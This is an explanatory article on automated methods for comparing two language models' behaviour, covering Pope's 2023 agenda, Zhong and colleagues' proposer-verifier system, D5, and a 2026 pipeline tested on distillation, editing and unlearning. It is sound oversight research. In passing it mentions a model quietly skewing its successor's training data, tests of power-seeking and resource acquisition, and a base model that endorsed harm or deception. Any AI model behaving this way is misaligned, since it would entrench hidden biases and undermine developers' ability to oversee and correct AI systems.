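# Automated comparison of how two language models behave

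## The 2023 proposal: grouping two models' answers to see what training changed

Automated comparison of language models means giving two models the same prompts and using software, usually including a third language model, to describe in words how their answers differ. The two are normally versions of one system, an earlier model (M1) and a changed model (M2) that a developer made from it. The developer may have fine-tuned M1 (trained it further on a smaller, more specific set of texts), edited a single fact it had stored, or tried to remove a body of knowledge. Researchers call any such step an intervention. Developers usually check whether an intervention did what they wanted, but its other effects are harder to find because most tests of language models measure a quality that somebody chose beforehand.

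*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known test of this kind that measures toxic language. It took 100,000 sentence beginnings from English web text, had models continue them, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. With 25 continuations per prompt, OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text for 48% of the harmless prompts. After further training on non-toxic text, the figure fell to 23%. This is a clear change, but the test covers only toxicity. The extra training could also have made GPT-2 more religious or worse at arithmetic without affecting the score. The score also depends on the detector. Gehman and colleagues note that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, so a model that only started mentioning minorities more often could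 score worse.

Anthropic describes a related problem in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). Some of its models scored 0 on a test of social bias, where 0 means no bias. The staff took this for progress until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not answering them, and the score, though correct, did not show this.

In April 2023, Quintin Pope's *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* proposed a way round this. The post summarises Pope's work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for research on AI alignment. Developers were already collecting many datasets that each tested one quality, and running them side by side. Pope objected that developers still had to know which qualities to look for and have a dataset for each.

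The proposal grew out of a worry about AIs that help build other AIs. Better training algorithms and better training data can both improve a model, and Pope tentatively thought that improving the data was riskier. Models seemed to get most of their behaviour from their data, whereas a new architecture seemed unlikely to make a model more hostile or more biased. Models were also closer to doing the data work themselves. Pope judged the models of early 2023 to be at or above human level on many simple data curation tasks, but "quite far from human-level at AI research".

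In Pope's main scenario, a model cleans the training data for its successor. The model has a slight bias against some demographic group, and part of its job is to delete texts it judges factually implausible. It deletes favourable texts about the group a little too often and hostile ones not often enough. The successor trains on the skewed set, becomes more biased, and cleans the data for the next model in turn. The same loop could affect writing style, with each model rewriting its training texts in the style it rates as good until little else is left. Pope presented these as imaginable scenarios and added that nobody could predict every such problem in advance. A comparison method should therefore catch flaws in the first round, while they are still small, including flaws nobody has thought to test for.

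### The procedure and the geese

The proposed procedure starts from the models' answers, without a preset list of qualities to look for. A researcher samples many texts from both models, for instance by giving each the same fixed collection of prompts, called a prompt bank. An embedding model then converts each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can treat these lists as positions in space and measure how far apart two answers are.

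An algorithm then sorts the pooled texts of both models into clusters of near neighbours, so any cluster can contain texts from either model. Pope calls the method unsupervised because nobody specifies what the clusters should be about. Another language model reads each cluster and writes a label for it, and the researcher calculates what share of the cluster came from the changed model. If both models supplied equally many texts and the intervention did nothing, that share should be about half in every cluster. A share of 90% means that the changed model produced nine texts of that sort for every one from the earlier model.

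The last step also uses a language model, which receives the label, the share and a statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judges whether the difference fits that intention or looks unexpected or dangerous. Pope hoped that a largely automated pipeline like this would let researchers try many fine-tuning methods quickly.

Pope's example is a cluster labelled "positive statements about geese" in which 90% of the texts come from the fine-tuned model. This could mean that fine-tuning made the model more favourable to geese, or only that the model now mentions them more often. In the second case, it may also account for 90% of a cluster labelled "negative statements about geese". Suppose the positive cluster holds 100 texts, 90 from the fine-tuned model and 10 from the earlier one, and the negative cluster holds 40, split 36 to 4. The fine-tuned model then made nine times as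 many statements about geese (126 against 14), but 71% of each model's statements were positive. The two models are equally favourable whatever the sizes of the clusters, because when a model has the same share of both clusters, that share cancels out of its ratio of positive to negative statements.

The geese illustrate one of four difficulties that Pope named. The texts relevant to a behaviour may be spread across many clusters, so no single cluster's share reveals it. With geese, a researcher at least knows which two labels to compare, but the texts relevant to a tendency to seek power, for example, could fall under dozens of labels that never mention power.

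Clusters can also mix opposite opinions, which can cause the method to miss a change. Texts praising geese and texts insulting geese are both about geese, so their embeddings may lie close together. If a cluster contains 50 friendly texts from the earlier model and 50 hostile texts from the changed model, the share is 50%, the same as if the intervention had done nothing.

Pope also warned that clustering on embeddings often picks up trivial quirks of phrasing. If fine-tuning taught a model to open every answer with the same polite phrase, the algorithm might well sort the texts by that phrase, and the uneven shares would not indicate a difference in content. A label may also misdescribe its cluster. The labelling model could describe a few striking texts and miss the rest, and the procedure has no step that tests a label on individual texts. Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues had published a method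 in 2022 that does score its descriptions, by how well they distinguish two sets of texts.

### Model-written evaluations

A comparison of answers can find only the differences that its prompt bank brings out. A large set of prompts already existed from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write tests for language models. The Persona part of their data covers 135 categories of behaviour, such as agreeableness, interest in science and willingness to defer to experts, with 1,000 statements for each.

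Each statement is labelled as either expressing a trait or opposing it, with a confidence score for how well it fits that label. For agreeableness, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) quotes "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" as a positive statement and gives one about enjoying confrontations and arguments as a negative statement. A researcher asks the model whether it would say each statement, and the model answers yes or no. Answering yes to an agreeable statement or no to a disagreeable one counts towards agreeableness. Using both kinds of statement helps to offset any general tendency to answer yes.

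*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* (2024), a study from the MATS programme, describes the simple method used to write such material for a sister dataset on the risks of advanced AI. The researchers gave a model a description of the behaviour they were worried about and some examples, then asked for a new question. In a separate request, they asked a model which of the possible answers would display the behaviour, and crowd workers spot-checked the output. Anthropic says this takes minutes, while tests written by people take days or months, but warns that people must still verify the questions, which may reflect the biases of the model that wrote them.

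A model's score can depend heavily on who wrote the questions. The sister dataset also contains human-written questions on the same 16 behaviours. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The human-written questions may not be the better measure, since an automated judge gave the model-written ones a higher average score for quality, 8.1 against 7.2. This comparison covers the risk questions and not the Persona statements, but it is a reason for caution about the absolute level of any such score. The problem matters less when two models answer the same questions and only the difference between their scores counts.

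The larger limitation for finding unexpected changes is that somebody chose the 135 traits in advance. A model that began mentioning geese in every explanation would get the same Persona scores as before, as long as its yes-or-no answers didn't change. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, note more generally that two models may agree on the first word and then differ in how they justify, hedge or elaborate. The statements are more useful as prompts than as a test. If models can answer at length and aren't scored on yes or no, the statements form a bank of 135,000 prompts, though it leans heavily towards values and personality.

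### The early code and its tables

Jacques Thibodeau, who helped write the agenda, published early code for the comparison in the GitHub repository *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, under the user name JayThibs. A March 2024 note describes it as a work in progress. The program gives each model the same statements, such as one about an AI acquiring resources for itself. It then embeds and clusters the results and uses a language model to identify the theme of each cluster. The published sample compares two OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003.

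| Theme of the statements | Texts in cluster | Share from davinci-002 | Share from davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and transparency | 247 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Helping humanity | 200 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Valuing and voicing individual perspectives | 194 | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Harm to humans from selfish or destructive behaviour | 191 | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Access to more resources | 190 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
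| Improving one's intelligence | 188 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the honesty cluster, the split of 49.4% to 50.6% is 122 texts against 125. The two models produced about equally many texts on honesty, as expected when both had received the same statements about it. The table doesn't show whether davinci-003 was readier to defend a lie, because the theme names only the subject, not what either model said about it. The design probably also pushes the shares towards half, because the code clusters each statement together with its response. Two answers to the same statement therefore share some text and will tend to land in the same cluster even if they contradict each other.

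The widest gap is in the cluster about harm to humans, which splits 57.6% to 42.4%. If its 191 texts were independent coin tosses, the standard error would be 3.6 percentage points, so the split is about two standard errors from even. One cluster in the sample is numbered 96, so there were probably around a hundred clusters, and about five of them would deviate that far by chance. This estimate is rough because the answers come in pairs, but the table includes no significance test. JayThibs also acknowledged the problem of scattered behaviour, expecting that there would be no single "power-seeking cluster" to look at.

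Another part of the code avoids the mixing of opinions by recording them. It sorts the statements into clusters and asks a model, under various personas, whether it approves of each statement. In a cluster of 90 statements about gaining and controlling resources, the "Google Chat" persona approved of 47.8% and the "Bing Chat Janus" persona approved of 15.6%. Unlike the davinci table, this result shows the direction of the difference. However, the method reduces every answer to approval or disapproval, a dimension chosen in advance.

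The agenda also had a related project, on whether a model can keep track of its own values and of what might change them. In *AISC project benchmarks for stable reflectivity*, Thibodeau (2023) sought collaborators for it at AI Safety Camp 2024, a programme that matches volunteers with research projects. They planned to write about 300 labelled examples for each of five skills, such as telling one's own values from those of others, so this project too would have produced a test of qualities chosen in advance. Work on open-ended comparison continued at the same time. In 2024, JayThibs's GitHub profile listed a new method for unsupervised evaluation of model behaviour as the current project, and in 2026 Pope and Thibodeau published a pipeline with two colleagues that clusters the prompts instead of the answers.

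## Writing and checking a description of how two sets of texts differ

Pope's clustering procedure did not test labels on individual texts. A year earlier, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a system in which one language model writes descriptions and a second checks them against individual texts. The system compares any two sets of texts, D₀ and D₁, such as tweets about the pandemic from last year and from this year. It aims to find a hypothesis, a sentence s such as "is optimistic about the pandemic", that is true more often of texts from D₁ than of texts from D₀.

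To score a hypothesis, take one text from each set, x₀ and x₁. The function h(x₁, x₀) equals 1 if people consider x₁ "more s" than x₀, by a majority vote of crowd workers, and 0 if they don't. The classification accuracy CA is the average of h over random pairs:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)], with x₀ drawn from D₀ and x₁ from D₁

If CA is 1, the sentence picks out the text from D₁ every time. If ties count as half, a useless sentence scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Finding the sentence with the highest CA is difficult because the number of possible sentences is unlimited and paying people to judge hundreds of pairs for each one is expensive. Zhong and colleagues used a model to address each problem.

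### The proposer and the verifier

The proposer was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its prompt contained five texts from each set, and GPT-3 had to complete a sentence comparing group 1 with group 0. Without restrictions, GPT-3 tended to make two claims at once or to describe a group as a whole, and neither kind of answer can be checked on a single text. The researchers therefore blocked words like "group" and cut the answer off at the first comma or full stop.

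Five random texts may not show the difference if the two sets overlap. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which set a text came from, then filled the prompts with texts from three pools: the 5% the classifier was most confident about, the top 20%, and all texts. They sampled from each pool ten times and took two completions each time, which gave 60 candidate hypotheses.

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It received one text from each set, labelled A and B, and a question such as whether sentence A is more positive. A model may lean towards "yes" whatever it reads, so the system asked again with the texts in the opposite order and combined the two answers:

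score = ½ (a − b + 1)

Here a is 1 if the verifier output "yes" with the D₁ text first, and b is 1 if it output "yes" with the D₀ text first; otherwise they are 0. "Yes" followed by "no" scores 1, "no" followed by "yes" scores 0, and the same answer twice scores ½, so a verifier that always outputs "yes" gives every hypothesis 0.5. The average over 400 random pairs estimates CA. The system ranked the 60 candidates by this estimate and kept the top five.

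The method needs both the proposer and the verifier. The proposer is given only ten texts at a time and may describe a difference that appears in them by chance. Zhong and colleagues found that even after training, it sometimes focused on a single text or wrote something unrelated to either set. The verifier can check a description against hundreds of texts but can't write one.

No training data existed for either job, so the researchers made some. They collected 302 hypotheses, ranging from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare", had GPT-3 write texts that fit each one, and paid crowd workers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned both models on this data.

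### The test on 54 datasets

The test used 54 datasets in which people had sorted texts into two classes and described one of the classes. The researchers rated the system's five descriptions for each dataset without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The table shows the number of datasets where at least one of the five had the same meaning as a human description or came close to it.

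| Proposer | Verifier | Datasets with a close description |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | No | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| 13 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | Yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |

Adding the verifier to the same proposer raised the number of datasets on which it succeeded from 4 to 17. Nobody tested the fine-tuned proposers without a verifier, so it isn't clear how much of their 61% and 76% success rates depends on it. Memorisation doesn't explain the gain from fine-tuning, since a proposer limited to repeating the 302 training hypotheses succeeded on only 10 datasets.

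The 76% is generous because it allows five attempts; the best system's top-ranked description alone was close on 32 datasets (59%). But the test was also too strict, because it treated the human descriptions as correct. One dataset was supposed to separate subjective from objective sentences, and several research groups had used it that way. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries. The researchers rated both descriptions as unrelated to the human ones, then reread the dataset's original paper and found that the sentences did come from film reviews and plot summaries.

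The system also did well at naming clusters of similar texts, the job that Pope later gave to a labelling model. On ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, its descriptions had an average CA of 0.80 according to crowd workers, compared with 0.77 for descriptions by a researcher who had read 20 sentences from each cluster. The comparison slightly favours the system, because the same researcher chose the best of its five descriptions.

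Even when the researchers gave the verifier the human descriptions, it often failed to tell the two classes apart, and it was worse than a simple rule at detecting whether a message contained a hyperlink. Models have improved greatly since, but their proposals still need checking. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour and decides for itself which ones are real. They estimated that 40% to 100% of the accepted patterns were false, depending on the method.

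### Adding a goal: D5

Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, most of which may not interest the user. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user state a goal and included it in the proposer's prompt. They called the task D5. In their example, a doctor wants to compare the side effects of drugs A and B using a collection of patients' reports for each. A useful answer would be that patients taking drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia.

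D5 judges one text at a time instead of comparing pairs. T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h is true of text x. Three crowd workers rate each text, with "certainly yes" counting as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75 and so on down to 0, and T is their average. The validity of a hypothesis is the difference between the averages for the two collections, A and B:

V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in A] − E[T(h, x) for x in B]

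Suppose A holds M2's answers and B holds M1's. If the raters are always certain, and a trait such as apologising appears in 30% of M2's answers and 10% of M1's, then V is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

The same figures also give the 2022 score, CA. If we draw one random answer from each model, the chance that only M2's contains an apology is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance that only M1's does is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. The remaining 0.66 is the chance of a tie, where both answers contain an apology or neither does. Each tie counts as half, so CA is 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60. For any trait that is either present or absent, CA is (1 + V)/2.

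This number is also the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The AUC is the chance that a random text from one model gets a higher score than a random text from the other, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The trait here has become three times as common, yet its AUC is only 0.60. Rare behaviour barely raises the AUC. If M2 threatens the user in 1% of its answers and M1 never does, the AUC is 0.505.

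When ratings are graded, two comparisons can have the same V but different AUCs, because V depends on the size of the gap between two ratings and AUC depends only on their order. V was 0.21 in two of D5's comparisons. One found that a cluster of Wikipedia sentences mentioned popular culture more often than other sentences did, with an AUC of 0.73. The other found more headlines about coronavirus in 2020 than in 2019, with an AUC of 0.65. The formula for yes-or-no ratings would give an AUC of about 0.60 for both.

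### Held-out data

A small sample can hide a real difference. If M2 apologizes in 30% of its answers and the other model in 10%, five answers from each will show no more apologies from M2 about a third of the time. A small sample can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist, and the texts that suggested it will fit it anyway. Choosing the best of 60 hypotheses adds to the problem, because some will score well by luck. A fair test therefore needs held-out data, meaning texts that weren't used to write or choose the hypothesis.

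D5 splits each collection into an exploration half and a validation half, and the system can use only the exploration half. The proposer writes 60 hypotheses from samples of up to 25 texts from each collection. A fine-tuned verifier then estimates V for each one, and the system discards any hypothesis that fails a t-test at the 0.001 level. A t-test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For hypotheses that researchers want to confirm, crowd workers rate texts from the validation half, and a second t-test checks whether V is above zero there too.

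In practice, V was much lower on the validation half. Zhong and colleagues published 13 findings that had passed the second test. The verifier's estimates of V for these findings average 0.29 on the exploration half, while the crowd workers' ratings average 0.12 on the validation half. The human figure was lower for all 13. Part of the drop probably comes from selection and part from the verifier answering yes too often, but the published figures don't separate the two. The verifier was better at ranking the findings. Its order agreed fairly well with the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be full agreement.

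### What stating a goal changes

To measure the effect of a goal, the researchers built SYND5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, the two collections differ in one way that is relevant to the goal and in another that is more obvious. For example, one collection might consist mostly of English texts about sports and the other mostly of French texts about art. If the goal is to compare topics, "is sports-related" is correct and "is in English" is wrong.

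With GPT-4 proposing hypotheses and a verifier choosing the best one, the system answered 27% of the problems correctly when it was given the goal and 15% when it wasn't. Without the verifier, the figures were 8% and 5%. An answer counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference description. When similar descriptions also counted, the full system scored 53% with the goal and 43% without it.

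Giving the system the user's goal improves its score partly because the system loses points for reporting a real difference that the user didn't ask about. That penalty may be the wrong incentive when someone is checking a changed model for surprises. If fine-tuning on sports articles made a model start answering in French, the switch to French would be the more important discovery. A goal helps when the user knows what kind of difference matters, but Pope's proposal was meant to avoid that assumption.

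A second collection, OPEND5, contains 675 real problems without known answers, such as comparing reviews by first-class and economy passengers. Of these, 131 concern machine learning, and some compare the outputs of two language models. On a sample of 100 problems, three of the researchers rated the relevance of hypotheses without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They rated 79% as fully relevant when it had and 52% when it hadn't. On a scale of 0 to 2, knowing the goal raised the researchers' average rating from 1.20 to 1.68, but raised crowd workers' average only from 1.44 to 1.56.

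Running the system on all of OPEND5 produced 3,296 hypotheses. Having human raters check them all was too expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to pass. The 13 that passed were published as findings, including one that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. D5 showed that the method could be applied to the outputs of two language models, but none of the 13 findings compared such outputs, so it did not show how well the method would work on them.

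### Confounding and matched prompts

A difference that passes every test can still be misleading. One of the 13 findings was that women mention children or family more often than men do when describing happy moments. Zhong and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that family matters more to women's relationships. Women may mention other people more often in general, including family. The raters may also associate women's activities with family and see a family theme that isn't there.

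The way the texts were collected can cause the same trouble. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from American politics. Parks are not a partisan issue, but talk of national parks helps to predict a politician's party because some states have much more public land than others. A system that picks the hypothesis with the highest CA could well report that one party cares more about parks. Xu and colleagues deal with this by comparing texts within groups that the researcher specifies, such as speeches on the same policy area.

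A researcher comparing two language models can give both the same prompts, so that the subject of the questions can't produce a difference between their answers. If M1 had answered mostly cooking questions and M2 mostly legal ones, the best hypothesis would be that M2 mentions courts more often, which would reflect the questions rather than the models. Pope and colleagues base their pipeline on matched prompts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also match the prompts when they compare models, but they find candidate differences by counting concepts that a neural network has learned to recognise, without asking a language model to propose them.

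Matching also affects how researchers should set aside data for testing. Two answers to the same prompt are often nearly alike, so the test would be too easy if one were used to write a hypothesis and the other to test it. Pope and colleagues therefore split the data by prompt, keeping all answers to a prompt on the same side.

Even with matched prompts, a description can miss the change that matters. If fine-tuning only made M2's answers longer, M2 would probably mention family, geese and courts more often than M1, and the hypothesis that it mentions any one of these more often could pass a test on held-out answers.

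## The 2026 pipeline from the proposal's authors, and what it found

In May 2026, Pope and Thibodeau, with Ajay Balaji and Xiaoli Fern, published a pipeline that combines matched prompts with a proposer and a verifier like those in Zhong's work.

### From prompts to themes

The pipeline uses embeddings to group similar prompts from a prompt bank into contexts. Pope and colleagues used three banks. The Persona statements already had 135 categories, which served as contexts. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, gave 15 contexts. BOLD, a set of 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences on subjects such as professions and religions, gave 50. The pipeline writes one hypothesis for each of the 200 contexts.

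Grouping the prompts instead of the answers removes two of the difficulties Pope named in 2023. Quirks of phrasing in the answers can't distort the groups, and opposite opinions no longer go unnoticed in an evenly split cluster, because the proposer receives both sets of answers and can describe the contrast.

The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-5, receives 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in at most about 100 words. Its instructions prioritize content over style. The pipeline cuts answers off at 112 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 80 words, which makes a difference in length less likely to be mistaken for a difference in content. This also hides anything a model does only later in an answer.

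The verifier, a cheaper model called Qwen3-Next, then receives the hypothesis and a single held-out answer with its prompt, but isn't told which model wrote the answer. It returns a number from 0 (certainly M2) to 100 (certainly M1). The pipeline repeats this for 80 to 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each model. This step can catch labels that misdescribe their texts, because a wrong description usually won't help the verifier tell the models apart.

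A Mann–Whitney test turns the scores into a p-value. It ranks all the answers by score and calculates how often chance alone would place M1's answers at least as far ahead of M2's as they were observed to be. It uses only the order of the scores, so it tests whether the AUC is above 0.5.

If none of the 135 Persona hypotheses helped the verifier tell the models apart, about seven would still have p-values below 0.05. The pipeline therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/135, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. This is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that don't help the verifier, at or below 5%. Zhong and colleagues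 tested only selected hypotheses on held-out texts, whereas the 2026 pipeline tests every one.

Finally, GPT-5 sorts the accepted hypotheses into themes and cites the hypotheses behind each one. A tendency scattered over dozens of contexts can then appear as a single theme. The pipeline also reports a cross-context AUC, which measures how well a hypothesis separates the models' answers in other contexts. The published pipeline omits the last step of the 2023 agenda and leaves the reader to judge whether a difference was intended or dangerous.

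Unless prompted otherwise, the proposer tends to describe the same obvious difference repeatedly. After every ten provisional successes, the pipeline therefore lists the themes already covered and prompts the proposer for different ones. When the researchers turned this step off for one comparison, the number of accepted hypotheses rose from 117 to 124 and the mean AUC from 0.70 to 0.76, but the hypotheses overlapped slightly more in wording. The number of accepted hypotheses therefore depends partly on how much variety the user asks for.

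### How small a difference the test can find

Suppose a hypothesis is useless and the verifier scores N answers, half from each model. The AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N). The smallest AUC that counts as significant is therefore about

minimum AUC ≈ 0.5 + z/√(3N)

where z is the number of standard errors that the threshold demands. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/135, z is about 3.4. The table gives the minimum at that threshold for the numbers of judgements that Pope and colleagues used.

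| Judgements per hypothesis | Where used | Minimum AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Personas added by prompt | 0.719 |
| 120 | Reasoning distillation | 0.679 |
| 200 | Knowledge editing | 0.638 |
| 400 | Unlearning | 0.598 |

With 120 judgements, the test would usually miss a hypothesis whose true AUC is 0.60. With 400, it would still miss one about half the time, because sampling error would push the measured AUC below the minimum needed to pass. The paper's formula requires about 590 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting such a hypothesis.

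The Benjamini–Hochberg limits become looser as more hypotheses pass. In the distillation case, 108 of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed, so the last one needed a p-value of only 0.04. By the formula, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.592, and the lowest accepted AUC was 0.593. A weak difference is therefore easier to confirm when M2 has also changed in many other ways. A single narrow side effect in an otherwise unchanged model must meet the strict threshold, although an auditor is most likely to overlook that kind of change.

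The formula also ignores ties, which matter when a behaviour is rare. If 1% of M2's answers and none of M1's contain threats, the AUC is only 0.505, and the formula gives a requirement of about 150,000 judgements at the strict threshold. The actual test corrects for ties, so it would need about 2,300 if the verifier gave one score to threats and another to everything else, which is still well above 400. The proposer would also have to notice the behaviour first, and there is only an 18% chance that its 20 answers from M2 include a threat.

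The researchers calculate that fees for the commercial models average about $0.09 per hypothesis, or about $18 for all 200 contexts, not counting the computing needed to produce the answers. Most of this is for GPT-5's output. At the paper's prices, raising the number of judgements from 120 to 590 would add only about $0.04 per hypothesis.

### Personas added by prompt

To test the pipeline on known differences, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as M1. M2 was the same model with an added instruction to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or a belief in Hinduism. They tested each of 36 traits four times and looked for it only in the 35 contexts about something else.

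With the Hindu persona, for example, one prompt asked about the statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. M1 answered as an AI and cited scientific understanding, while M2 brought up the Vedas and dharma. The proposer wrote that M2 "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens", and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged that this description matched the persona.

The pipeline recovered every persona in all four runs, meaning that at least one of the 35 contexts produced a matching hypothesis. On average, 65% of contexts did. The pipeline recovered the wish to influence the world in 88% of contexts, opposition to immigration in 38% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%. Pope and colleagues attribute the last two figures to Gemini's reluctance to express such views. They think other low scores, such as 46% for support of gun rights, arose because the persona appeared only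 when a prompt touched on the subject. But statements opposing LGBTQ rights were among the best prompts for revealing other personas, doing so 87% of the time.

Requiring only one match in 35 attempts is a lenient test. If the judging model wrongly accepted just 5% of hypotheses, 83% of runs would contain at least one false match. Its actual error rate is uncertain. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. A few false matches hardly matter for a persona that matched in 30 contexts, but a 10% match rate means only three or four matches, and some of those could be mistakes.

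The larger problem is that a persona added by prompt may be much easier to find than a change made by training. An instruction to play a part affects almost every answer, and the accepted hypotheses in the recovery test had a mean AUC of 0.94, compared with means of 0.58 to 0.74 in the three real cases. The test shows that the pipeline can describe a strong difference correctly, but not how often it would find a weak one. To measure that, researchers would need to train weak traits of known strength into a model, which the paper doesn't report doing.

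### Three real interventions

The three real cases differ in how much their developers meant to change. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Intervention | Prompt bank | Accepted hypotheses | Mean AUC | Mean cross-context AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
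| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41.0 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | none | none |
| | BOLD | 10.0 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

Pope and colleagues interpret these results as ranging from large interventions to subtle ones. The Persona rows fit that interpretation, but on BOLD, editing produced more accepted hypotheses than distillation. Each hypothesis received 200 judgements for editing and 120 for distillation, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

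**Reasoning distillation.** M1 was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and M2 was a version trained on step-by-step reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. As expected, M2 analysed the prompts and stayed on the subject. It also presented itself as an AI without personal goals and favoured human supervision, while M1 often spoke as a human with anecdotes and sometimes endorsed harm or deception. The researchers suggest that M2's traits came from DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive training on human feedback. It is also possible that M1 had little or no training as an assistant, since its answers contained stray song quotations and survey questions, which are typical of a raw text predictor. In that case, almost any assistant might differ from M1 in some of the same ways.

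The distillation case also shows that long answers can reveal more than a yes-or-no test. M2's score on the narcissism statements rose by only 0.04, yet the hypothesis for that context had an AUC of 0.90, because M2 discussed what the statements meant while M1 bluntly accepted or rejected them. Another theme, based on six hypotheses, was that M2 occasionally used the Chinese government's framing of political subjects.

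**Knowledge editing.** The researchers changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact directly in a model's parameters. One edit changed the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, Albania, and another placed a different man in Tajikistan. The edits worked, raising accuracy on the new facts from 36% to 98%. Persona's yes-or-no scores changed by only 0.015 on average.

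The written answers had changed much more. When M2 completed sentences about actors and other entertainers, it routinely described these people as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human rights awards, often with a link to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.877 in its own context and 0.555 elsewhere. GPT-5 cited 30 accepted hypotheses for the wider theme of drifting into such politics. M2 also tended to turn open prompts into questionnaires with rating scales and answer keys.

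Tirana and Tajikistan were among the edited facts, so spillover is a plausible explanation, and Pope and colleagues favour it. M2 also repeatedly mentioned Belarus, which appears in none of the ten edits. A second set of edits, for example about South America, would show whether the political theme depends on the content of the edits. A standard check had already indicated some damage, with a score of only 0.80 for the stability of unrelated facts about similar subjects, but it did not show what kind of damage it was.

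**Unlearning.** M1 was Llama 2 7B, and M2 was a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The pipeline accepted no Persona hypotheses in any of the three runs, despite 400 judgements for each. This is good evidence that it doesn't readily report false differences. The most direct test would be to compare a model with an identical copy of itself, but the researchers report no such comparison.

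On BOLD, M2 more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words or got facts wrong. The effect was mild; the highest AUC was 0.644. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The researchers consider this a strength, since the pipeline found side effects using prompts unrelated to the intervention. But the pipeline also missed the one change the developers had intended, because the prompt banks did not elicit it.

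### How far to trust an accepted hypothesis

The test applies to a whole description, which may contain half a dozen claims. In the distillation case, one hypothesis described M1 as giving contradictory answers and irrelevant anecdotes about human monitoring, and M2 as staying focused and generally finding monitoring appropriate. Its AUC was 0.730 on prompts about monitoring and 0.846 on other prompts. The verifier was probably relying on the anecdotes and contradictions, so the result is weak evidence about M2's attitude to monitoring. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted hypothesis is a statistically supported indicator of a difference, and that not every clause has to be accurate.

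The clauses could be tested separately. The researchers did score shortened versions of some hypotheses, and the AUC of the one about narcissism fell from 0.900 to 0.746, so the words they cut had contributed much of its predictive power.

The themes are easier to read, but they are not statistically tested themselves. In the unlearning case, GPT-5 listed the appearance of offensive or threatening content as a theme, based on a single hypothesis about music with an AUC of 0.572. That hypothesis mentioned one threatening quotation among several other differences. A reader who saw only the list of themes could think there was a safety problem. The researchers leave statistical tests for themes to future work.

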